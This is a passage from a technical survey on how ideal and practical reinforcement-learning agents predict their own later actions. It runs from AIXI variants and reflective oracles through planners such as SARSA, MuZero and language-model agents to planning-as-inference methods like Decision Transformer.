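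The single number is also hard to reuse. Suppose that AIQI learns about options A and B from the records of another agent, which takes the 10 only four times in ten. AIQI learns that B is worth 4 and chooses A, even though it would have taken the 10 itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn good behavior from another policy's history even when some agent could, while AIXI always learns it in such cases. An agent with separate models of the world and of itself could keep its world model and replace its self-model.

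### The grain-of-truth condition

All these convergence proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, a condition known as a grain of truth. An ordinary forecaster can meet this condition with a long enough list of hypotheses. Meeting it is harder for an agent that predicts its own actions, because its policy depends on its predictions. Adding that policy to the list changes the predictions, which may change the policy.

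In the A and B example, an agent with τ = 0.2 takes the 10 with probability 0.9, so one of its two hypotheses is exactly right about the second choice. But an agent that mixes all computable policies is not computable, so its own policy is not in the mixture. The same problem arises between agents. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter observes that one AIXI is not a computable environment for another, and he considers the grain-of-truth problem the most important fundamental problem in game theory.

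Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was in the class of policies it considers, and left finding such classes to later work. One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the opposite of what the oracle predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, with equal probabilities. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that such oracles exist as mathematical objects.

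With an oracle of this kind, a class of policies can contain agents that predict with a mixture of all the policies in that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies the method to Self-AIXI, but notes that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any pair of policy and environment classes. Kim and Lee use the same method for AIQI, which must then break ties at random. An ideal agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about itself, but it may have to be unsure which of two equally good options it will choose.

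### Predicting actions and observations together

AIXI is what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a dualistic agent, one that exists outside its environment and only exchanges signals with it. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead predict a single sequence in which their own actions alternate with what they observe. They initially give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share part of a program. The predicting agents therefore start with some expectation that others resemble them, and they treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do.

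In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Kim and Lee's agents instead settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each player's behavior is nearly the best response to the others'.

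Wyeth argues that separate and joint beliefs differ less than they seem. With reflective oracles, each kind of agent gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other kind does. The choice between them therefore sets a starting bias that experience can correct, and Self-AIXI can come to predict much as an embedded agent does.

He also notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Self-AIXI should count each option it considers as evidence about its own policy. If it does, resisting a temptation today raises the probability it assigns to resisting tomorrow, much as in Ainslie's account of private rules.

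### What the limits leave open

Most of these theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity and give no bound on how long that takes. Exploration alone can take a very long time. If an agent has two actions and explores at random on one step in a thousand, it makes a particular random move once in 2,000 steps on average. If it can discover a better plan only by making three particular random moves in a row, it will succeed about once in 8 billion attempts.

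The theorems also leave out the losses an agent suffers on the way to optimal behavior. Kim and Lee compare an agent with the best that could be done from its present situation, so an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as optimal if nothing could do better from there. If one of the two actions were always fatal, the same agent would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting some of the strongest standards of asymptotic optimality are certain to die, and they chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI.

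An agent that matches AIXI may still perform poorly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI's score on a standard measure of intelligence can be close to the lowest possible if the measure weights environments differently than AIXI does. Under other weights, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. A finite agent may therefore need a good initial self-prediction or a way to correct a bad one quickly, and the limit theorems provide neither.

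### Recovering a world model from behavior

Theorems about world models are more informative about finite agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues show how to recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices alone. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability P that an action in a certain state leads to a particular result. She gives the agent the goal of trying the action N times and getting the result either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these two options.

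A competent agent commits to the likelier alternative. When k is small, that is "more than k", and when k is large, it is "at most k". If the agent switches at k, then k/N is an estimate of P. Suppose that the agent's chance of meeting each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ].

With P = 0.5 and N = 100, the bound is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for an agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success. The bound shrinks as N grows, so competence at longer goals reveals a more accurate model. The 2025 proof assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The 2026 extension to partly hidden states also covers agents that choose partly at random.

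Competence at one-step goals doesn't imply this, because an agent can choose the action most likely to succeed immediately by ranking its actions, without knowing how likely each is to succeed. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent stores it in a separate component or consults it when planning.

The extraction method does not apply to AIQI, because the method needs an agent that can pursue many different goals on request and AIQI maximizes one fixed reward. An agent with only one goal may never have to distinguish two environments that call for the same behavior. This is consistent with Kim and Lee's conclusion that near-optimal behavior in the long run does not require an explicit world model.

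### Whether a similar theorem could reveal a self-model

No comparable theorem seems to exist for an agent's model of itself, and the same method would not produce one. Suppose the experimenter asks the agent to choose between turning left at most k times in N attempts and turning left more than k times. The agent can do either at will, so the experimenter can't learn from its choice how often it would otherwise turn left. Spohn and Levi raised the same problem about bets on one's own acts. Asking about ability doesn't help, because an agent asked to solve at most k puzzles can fail on purpose.

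A fixed reward avoids this problem. The agent chooses between x points for certain and attempting a task that earns 10 points if it succeeds. An agent that chooses well will attempt the task when 10p is above x, where p is its probability of success. An experimenter can vary x to find where the agent switches, and calculate p from that value. Any agent that reliably makes good choices of this kind must therefore have a policy that reflects p, but we can't infer from this which actions it expects to take.

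An experimenter can learn more by offering choices that depend on the agent's later behavior in more ways. For example, varying the price of each day between offers would reveal how many days the agent expects to take. Even then, the agent need not get these figures from a separate self-model if its later self will simply do the best thing available.

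## Working planners and how little they represent of their own future behavior

The ideal agents in these theorems could never run, but many planners do, and an engineer can inspect what each one computes about its own later actions. Each working planner shows that a certain level of self-prediction is enough in one domain, but not that every domain needs it.

### Learned values and the cliff-walking task

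An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that an agent expects after taking action a in state s. A model-free agent learns these values by trial and error, adjusting one of them after every step. The adjustment needs an assumption about what the agent will do next, and the two standard methods make different assumptions. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the rule

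Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the adjustment. SARSA uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where a′ is the action the agent really takes in s′. Q-learning assumes that its next action will be the best one, whereas SARSA waits to see what the action is.

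Sutton and Barto (2018) compare the two in *Reinforcement Learning* on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but one time in ten it moves at random to explore.

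Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. SARSA learns a detour through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps if it follows the top row. During learning, however, SARSA loses about 25 points per trip, while Q-learning loses about 50.

The difference comes from the random moves. One random move in four goes down, so the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of falling at each square along the edge, or about 22 percent over ten squares. On average, the edge path saves four steps but loses more than 22 points to falls. SARSA learns from the moves it makes, including the random ones, so its values reflect these falls. Q-learning's values leave them out, much as a naive planner leaves out its own later lapses.

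Which prediction is better depends on how the agent will behave later. If it stopped exploring, Q-learning's path would be the best one, and SARSA would at first keep taking a detour that was useful only while the agent made random moves. Sutton and Barto note that if the random moves gradually become rarer, both methods end up on the shortest path.

SARSA does not distinguish the agent's own random moves from chance events in the environment. Like AIQI's predicted return, each value it learns is a single number that combines the effects of both the agent and the environment. If the agent never moved at random but a wind pushed it downward 2.5 percent of the time, SARSA would learn similar values. Q-learning would also avoid the edge in that case, because it ignores only the risks that come from the agent's own random moves.

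Q-learning also overestimates future reward when its estimates are noisy, because it assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that ten actions each lose 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has tried each of them once. The highest of the ten results will be about 1.4 on average, so the agent expects a gain even though every action loses in the long run. Double Q-learning, a variant, removes this bias by keeping two sets of estimates from separate experiences and using one to pick the next action and the other to value it.

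### Model predictive control

Model predictive control makes a much more detailed forecast but discards most of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the method: the controller works out the best course over a limited horizon, executes only the first action, and repeats the calculation from the state it reaches. The plan is usually open-loop, and its forecast of later actions is routinely wrong because the controller will have replanned by then.

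A small example shows why this can be harmless. A cart is 10 meters from its target, and the controller can move it twice. The penalty for each move is the square of its length plus the square of the distance that remains afterwards. Random gusts, which average zero, also push the cart. If the controller ignores the gusts, its best plan is to move 6 meters and then 2. Suppose that after the first move a gust leaves the cart 7 meters from the target instead of 4. The controller replans and moves 3.5 meters instead of the 2 it had forecast. The first move was still optimal. With penalties of this form, the gusts add the same amount to the expected total for every first move, so a planner that had accounted for every possible gust, and its own response to each, would also have chosen 6 meters.

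Zhu describes a related result called certainty equivalence. If a system is linear, its costs are quadratic and its noise follows a normal distribution, the best controller acts as if its estimate of the current state were exact.

Outside such cases, a wrong forecast of later actions does damage only if it changes which first action looks best. This happens when the point of the first action is to allow a better response later. The open-loop planner made this mistake when it kept refusing a worthwhile test, however often it replanned. The moving horizon can also cause trouble, as it did for the two-step agent that waited forever for a slightly larger reward. Engineers often deal with this by adding a final cost to the detailed plan. This single number stands for everything after the horizon, so it includes a prediction of the planner's own later behavior.

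Robotics researchers still use this method with learned models. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a planner samples sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that would end closest to the goal. It carries out the first part of that sequence and plans again.

### Why rollout improves on its base policy

Rollout, the method that improved TD-Gammon, takes the action with the best result when a base policy makes all later choices in simulation. To prove that this never does worse than the base policy, write V(s) for the total reward that the base policy would collect from state s. One of the actions the planner considers in s is the base policy's own choice, and for that action the simulated total is exactly V(s). The planner takes the action with the highest total, so for that action

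V(s) ≤ r + V(s′).

The same inequality holds at the next state, and at each one after that. Substituting each into the one before gives

V(s₀) ≤ r₀ + V(s₁) ≤ r₀ + r₁ + V(s₂) ≤ … ≤ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T.

The left side is what the base policy would have collected from the start, and the right side is what the planner actually collects. If outcomes are random, the same steps work with averages. The proof assumes only that the planner could follow the base policy, not that it will.

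Suppose that the grid robot's base policy takes the direct step at e, at a cost of 8, instead of the detour that costs 7. At the start, the robot uses rollout to predict a total cost of 19 for the route through d, and it chooses that route. When it reaches e, it simulates both continuations, finds that the detour has the lower cost and takes it. The total is 18 instead of 19 because the robot failed to predict that it would take the detour.

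The proof requires exact simulations. If each simulated total can be wrong by up to 0.1, the planner may pick an action that is worse than the base policy's by up to 0.2, and over ten steps it could lose 2 points. Rollout is also not guaranteed to improve on the base policy. With a base policy that always moves up, rollout would get stuck in the up-and-down example, as Self-AIXI did.

### Options

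In the late 1990s Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed a way to plan over whole stretches of behavior, which they called options. An option such as "go to the door" has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. A planner doesn't need to look inside it. It needs the expected reward along the way, R(s, o), and a figure for each state s′ in which the option o might end,

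F(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k · (probability that o ends in s′ after k steps),

where the sum runs over the possible durations k. Bellman's equation then becomes

V(s) = max over o of [ R(s, o) + Σ F(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) ].

The figure F combines outcome and duration because the average duration doesn't determine a reward's discounted value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward after exactly five steps keeps 59 percent of its value. If the option takes either one step or nine, with equal probability, the average duration is still five steps, but the reward keeps an average of 64 percent.

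Suppose a delivery robot can take the corridor, which takes 4 minutes and delivers the parcel 90 percent of the time, or the lift, which takes 2 minutes and delivers it 70 percent of the time. Each minute subtracts 1 from a route's value, and there is no discounting. For a parcel worth 20, the corridor is worth 14 and the lift 12. For a parcel worth 5, the corridor is worth 0.5 and the lift 1.5. The robot can choose correctly in both cases if it stores each route's duration and success rate, but not if it stores only a single value for each route, because the better route depends on what the parcel is worth.

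These figures are self-predictions, since they depend on how the robot will move, but they contain none of its individual movements. They become outdated if the robot gets better at using the lift. The planner can also check after every step whether another option has become more valuable, and switch to it without finishing the current one. By the same argument as for rollout, switching this way does at least as well as always finishing.

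Some language-model agents plan in a similar way. In *SimWorld* (2025), an agent can issue an instruction to go to the nearest chair and sit down, and a separate module breaks this into "navigate" and "sit down" and works out the individual movements. *Lookahead-R* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a call to an outside tool will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be. These predictions resemble the ones for an option, although they describe the tool's behavior more than the agent's.

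### AlphaZero and MuZero

For every position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a value, which is a single number estimating the result of the game, and a policy, which forecasts the next move by giving each legal move a probability. The program uses both to search a tree of possible continuations. In each simulation, it follows moves that have done well so far, or that have a high probability and few visits, until it reaches a new position. The network scores that position, and the program averages the score into its estimate for every position along the path. After several hundred simulations, it chooses a move according to how often it visited each one.

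Training then teaches the policy output to predict what the search chose. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10 percent, but the search looks further ahead and spends 60 percent of its visits on it. Training raises the network's probability for that move in similar positions toward 60 percent. The next search starts from this better forecast and can use its simulations to look for even better moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches. This resembles rollout with a base policy that is repeatedly trained to match the planner's choices.

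MuZero does the same without being given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state and learns to predict how that state changes after each possible action. The state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't have to match the board or the screen. During training, MuZero makes these predictions up to five steps ahead, so the network learns to predict the move that its own search will choose several turns later, given the moves in between.

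MuZero predicts its own decisions more directly than any other planner described so far, but like AlphaZero, it has no self-concept. It also doesn't commit to the forecast, which only determines which moves the search explores first. A bad forecast wastes simulations, but it leads to a bad move only if time runs out before the search corrects it.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also beat the best earlier model-free program on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

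### How much of the search and the network they need

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of MuZero to see which mattered. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. MuZero can use search to set the policy's training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final test. The table gives the median score for each combination, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full program 100. When the program didn't use search to set the targets, it computed them by looking only one step ahead.

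| Search sets the targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

An agent that trained with search but acted on its policy network alone kept a median of about nine tenths of the full score across tasks. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came from improving the policy during training. Search during the test still mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

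Hamrick and colleagues also simplified the search. In one version, the program compared options only for the first move and then sampled all later moves from its policy network, which is close to rollout. This version learned as good a policy as the full tree search did in every task except Go. Limiting the search to two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

Removing the policy network's guidance did much more harm. Hamrick and colleagues took trained agents and replaced their search with one that tried every action and chose by value alone. Performance collapsed, even when the search could use a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations were enough to try each of the five actions once, yet picking the action with the highest value did far worse than following the policy without search. They attribute this to value estimates being less reliable for actions the policy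 rarely takes. A high score for one of those actions is often an error, and a search that tries every action will find it. For these agents, the one-number prediction works only when a forecast of the agent's actions keeps the search close to what the policy usually does.

More search did not always help either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long simulated sequences. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and that its scores leveled off at about 100 simulations. In Go, its play kept improving with search times up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training.

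The training method also matters. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning and removed the search, and the agent learned the game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent predicting its own search. Hamrick and colleagues caution that they studied one task at a time, mostly with full information and little randomness. They suggest that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning.

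### Planners for language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents face the same choices about how far to look ahead and when to replan. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent modeled on predictive control. At each step, a language model proposes up to eight actions, predicts the immediate result of each, and scores each result from 0 to 100 for progress and risk, with lower scores being better. A formula converts the scores into weights. With the usual settings, an action scored 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one scored 40. The model considers these weights when choosing an action, then observes what happens and starts again. It doesn't simulate anything it will do after the next step, so each action's score has to account for whatever would follow.

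On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent completed 65.7 percent of tasks with Google's Gemma 4 model. ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons and then takes one action at a time, completed 20.1 percent. Most of the gain must come from parts of the design other than comparing imagined futures, because the agent still completed 60.4 percent when Lu and colleagues let it propose only one action per step. The agent took about 13 times as long per step as ReAct, and with a smaller model it did slightly worse than ReAct on a set of science tasks.

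In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can plan everything at the start. They gave language models questions that required a series of searches in databases or documents. One agent chose a single search at a time, while the other wrote out the whole series in advance and replanned only if a search failed. On one set of database questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.6 percent correctly step by step and 80.4 percent with a full plan, and the full plan needed little more than a third as much input text. Across the other models and datasets, neither method was consistently more accurate.

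A full plan of this kind predicts each of the agent's later actions, but it leaves gaps for what the agent doesn't know yet. A step can refer to the output of an earlier one. For example, the plan can be to find Instagram's parent company and then look up how many employees that company has. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with a full plan made the error of repeating an identical search in 2 percent of the questions in one dataset, compared with 29 percent for the step-by-step agent. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions, and expect that step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore.

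Results from less predictable settings support that limit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that plans made before any contact with the environment often break constraints that become visible only during execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that web agents completed more of their subgoals after exploring once and replanning, even though the new plans looked less like human plans.

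*PilotRL* (2025) tested an agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with written instructions. Keeping each plan for five steps, instead of revising it at every step, lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 percent and made its routes longer. The agent had trained with a new plan at every step, however, so part of the drop may come from following old plans for the first time.

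## Planning by inference, and sequence models that predict their own actions

The planners in the last section work forward from possible actions to their results. A planner can also work backward, by assuming that it has reached its goal and inferring which actions probably led there. To do this, it treats its own later actions as unknowns, like tomorrow's weather, and gives each a probability.

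### Inferring actions from success

Let τ be a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, and let R(τ) be its total reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the standard formula by supposing that each step counts as a success with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. (Rewards must then be zero or negative, but subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them makes them so.) The probability of a trajectory, given success at every step, is

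P(τ | success) ∝ P(τ) · exp(R(τ)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior probability P(τ) multiplies the chance of each result in the environment by the prior probability of each action.

The prior over actions is a prediction the planner makes about itself before considering the goal. Levine makes all actions equally probable and points out that this loses no generality, because a planner can move any other prior into the reward. For example, making one action one-ninth as probable as another has the same effect as reducing its reward by ln 9, or about 2.2. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish an action the agent rarely takes from one it dislikes.

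Consider again the choice between option A, which gives 5, and option B, which leads to a second choice between 10 and 0. Suppose the prior makes A and B equally probable, and the planner predicts it would take the 10 four times in ten. The weight of A is 0.5 × e⁵, or about 74. The weight of B followed by the 10 is 0.2 × e¹⁰, or about 4,405, and the weight of B followed by the 0 is 0.3. The planner therefore chooses B with a probability of 98 percent.

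That is the right choice if the later self will also reason backward from success, because it will then almost certainly take the 10. But if four in ten is an accurate forecast of what the later self will do, B is worth only 4, and the planner has made the naive planner's mistake of treating a fact about its later behavior as something it can still change.

### Counting on luck

The formula revises the planner's beliefs about chance in the same way, but the actual odds do not change. Suppose that a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while a safe action pays 5. If the planner assumes a return of 10 and infers which action led to it, it will always choose the gamble, because the safe action never pays 10, even though the gamble's expected return is only 1.

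The exponential formula makes a milder version of this error. The gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,203, against about 148 for the safe action. If the two were equally probable at the start, the planner gambles 94 percent of the time. It values the gamble at ln 2,203, or 7.7, instead of 1. In general, the formula replaces Bellman's average over next states with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)),

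so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. As Levine explains, the planner in effect assumes that it has some control over the environment as well as over its actions.

He corrects this by fixing the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting the inference change only the actions. Each action is then valued by its ordinary average reward again, which is 1 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action. The corrected planner maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so it still gambles about 2 percent of the time. Scaling up the rewards makes that percentage as small as the designer likes.

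This correction does not help with the unreliable later self, because the inference can still change the later actions. A planner that expects to take the 10 only 40% of the time has to treat that choice as part of the environment, as a sophisticated planner does.

### Which inference is planning

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, separate two questions that the standard formula runs together. One is how to treat risk. They value a plan at

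(1/λ) · log E[ exp(λR) ],

where E is the average over outcomes. With λ = 1, the gamble is worth 7.7, as before. With λ = 0.1 it is worth about 1.6, and as λ approaches 0 its value approaches the true average of 1.

Methods also differ in how they treat the later actions. Some average over them using a uniform prior. As λ approaches 0, this amounts to predicting that the later self will choose at random, so option B is worth 5 instead of 10. Other methods look for the best fixed sequence of actions, or open-loop plan. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximize over policies, which gives the same results as exact backward induction. The best policy, the best fixed sequence and the best single trajectory can differ only when the environment is random.

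More recently, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) treats the whole policy as the unknown to be inferred and gives each policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected return. The planner averages the returns before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome gets no extra weight. The gamble has a weight of e¹ and the safe action e⁵, which again makes the safe action 98 percent probable.

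In one-step problems, Tolpin's method agrees with Levine's corrected one, but the two can differ when an agent returns to the same state. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 1 or wait for nothing, and waiting brings it back to the same choice 90 percent of the time. Tolpin's agent draws one policy and keeps to it, with a 73 percent chance that the policy is to stop. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy chooses again on each visit and stops only about 22 percent of the time, because it values the chance to make further random choices. The value it places on waiting therefore depends on how randomly it expects to act later.

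These probabilities need not reflect the agent's uncertainty about its environment. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate this with a set of actions, one of which has an unknown payoff. That action always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal probability. One other action pays 1, and the rest pay slightly less than 1. An agent that will choose many times should try the unknown action once, because a single try reveals its payoff. But the action's expected reward is 0, so an agent that chooses among 100 actions with probabilities proportional to exp(expected reward) tries it only about once in 270 rounds.

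Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. It picks a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true, so it tries the unknown action half the time. O'Donoghue and his co-authors show that K-learning, a modified form of planning by inference, also explores well.

### Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer

In 2021 two groups applied the idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and trained them on recorded behavior. Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the total reward the agent went on to receive. To use it, an operator enters a high total reward as the target, and the network outputs the action that usually preceded such a reward. Trajectory Transformer predicts states as well as actions, and searches its predicted continuations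 for one with a high reward.

Decision Transformer is given a target for its total future reward and predicts only its next action, whereas Trajectory Transformer predicts its later actions one after another.

Decision Transformer's designers wrote that it "simply outputs the optimal actions", and it did well on the usual tests. The transformer contributed little to these results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a much smaller network without a transformer, also trained to predict actions from returns, matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

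Those tests hid a weakness because they contain little randomness. If a sequence of actions once led to a high return in a deterministic environment, repeating it will give the same return. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a simple random environment where this fails. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble also gives 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. In data where the agent chose at random, one third of the trajectories with a return of 1 came from this gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, and receives −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 on average. More data would not help, since the agent has already learned the correct conditional probabilities.

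They prove that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if learning that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help to predict chance events, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the earlier example, every gamble, including the lucky ones, would then be labelled with a return of 1, and a request for 5 would select the safe action.

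Paster and colleagues compared the best performance of three methods on tasks with random elements, using a scale on which the highest possible average is 1. One of them, the value-based method, learns action values, as Q-learning does.

| Task | Conditioning on return | Value-based method | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

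Conditioning on return still beat the value-based method at Connect Four, so randomness doesn't always make it the worse choice. A separate problem arises when the target return is far above any in the data, because training then doesn't constrain what the network will do.

### Imitating one's own successes

Designers of language models now use a simpler form of the idea in training. They have a model attempt many problems, then train it to imitate the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate. Here the prior over actions is the model's old policy, and training reweights each action in proportion to how often it led to success when the old policy made the later choices.

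The method can be very slow. In Russo's example, an agent chooses equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50.5 percent of the time. The better action accounts for 50.5 percent of the agent's successes, so imitating those successes raises its success rate only from 50 percent to 50.005 percent. Always taking the better action would raise it to 50.5 percent.

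Russo's proof covers outcomes that either succeed or fail. Other rewards must first be converted to successes or failures, and the wrong conversion brings back the optimism error. If only a return of 10 counts as a success, the agent learns to gamble. Russo instead scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled return, so a return of 5 counts as a success half the time. An agent that starts by choosing the gamble and the safe action equally often would choose the safe one 5/6 of the time after one round of imitation, and its average return would rise from 3 to 4.33. A second round would raise it to 4.85.

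A high threshold can still work better. Russo simulated 100 actions, of which 99 gave rewards that averaged 0.5 and varied widely, while one reliably gave about 0.9. With moderately high thresholds, the agent identified the reliable action faster than it did with his unbiased labels. Very high thresholds led it to choose the volatile actions and perform worse.

Repeated rounds can also correct a pessimistic self-prediction. Suppose an agent chooses A and B equally often, and takes the 10 after B four times in ten. With Russo's labels, A succeeds half the time and B only 40 percent of the time, so after one round the probability of choosing B falls to 44 percent. But the agent has also learned to take the 10 every time, because the 0 never counts as a success. B now always succeeds, so the next round raises the probability of choosing it to 62 percent. A planner that ran rollouts with the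 same fixed base policy would choose A every time. This agent recovers because it still tries B and updates its forecast of what follows.

When a model generates text, each word it chooses is added to the text unchanged, so the environment introduces no randomness. It does introduce randomness when the model has to wait for a person's reply or the result of a web search.

### The prize-or-frog problem

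A model that predicts its own actions can make another mistake after it has acted. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

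The model works perfectly as a predictor of the expert. It first gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts with certainty that the expert will find it.

Now let the model choose for itself. It samples an action from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it concludes that box 1 holds the prize:

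P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

It would have been just as certain about box 2 if the coin had landed the other way. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error can lead to a worse choice. If the prize is worth 10, the frog 0 and a safe alternative 6, a planner that reasons this way values either box at 10, so it turns down the safe alternative and gets 5 on average.

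The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a), which means that something outside the model set it. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice did not, so the model has to drop that link when it updates. If θ is the hidden fact and o is what the model observes after acting, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

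The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. The model learns only from what it finds, so its belief about the prize stays at 1/2 until it opens the box.

When outcomes are noisy, the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. In another example, one of five slot machines pays 75 percent of the time and the others pay 25 percent. An expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20 to 33 percent, because the expert's supposed choice is stronger evidence than the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8 percent. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays with each method. The model mostly repeated a wrong machine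 in two of the three runs with the first method, but moved toward the best machine in all three with the second.

Conditioning on a desired return is a related mistake. The agent chooses the target without knowing the hidden facts, then updates as if the target were evidence about them. An agent that conditions on a return of 10 and infers that the gamble will succeed is deluded in the same way as one that infers from its choice to open a box that the prize is inside.

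An agent's own choice can sometimes be real evidence. When an embedded agent faces an exact copy of itself, its choice is evidence of what the copy will choose, because the same program produces both choices. The coin toss and the prize have no such connection.

### What the remedy requires

Applying the second formula requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert's actions, and the recordings alone don't contain this information. In the recordings, the opened box always held the prize, but this would also be true if the prize appeared in whichever box someone opened. In that case, the model's prediction of a prize would be correct.

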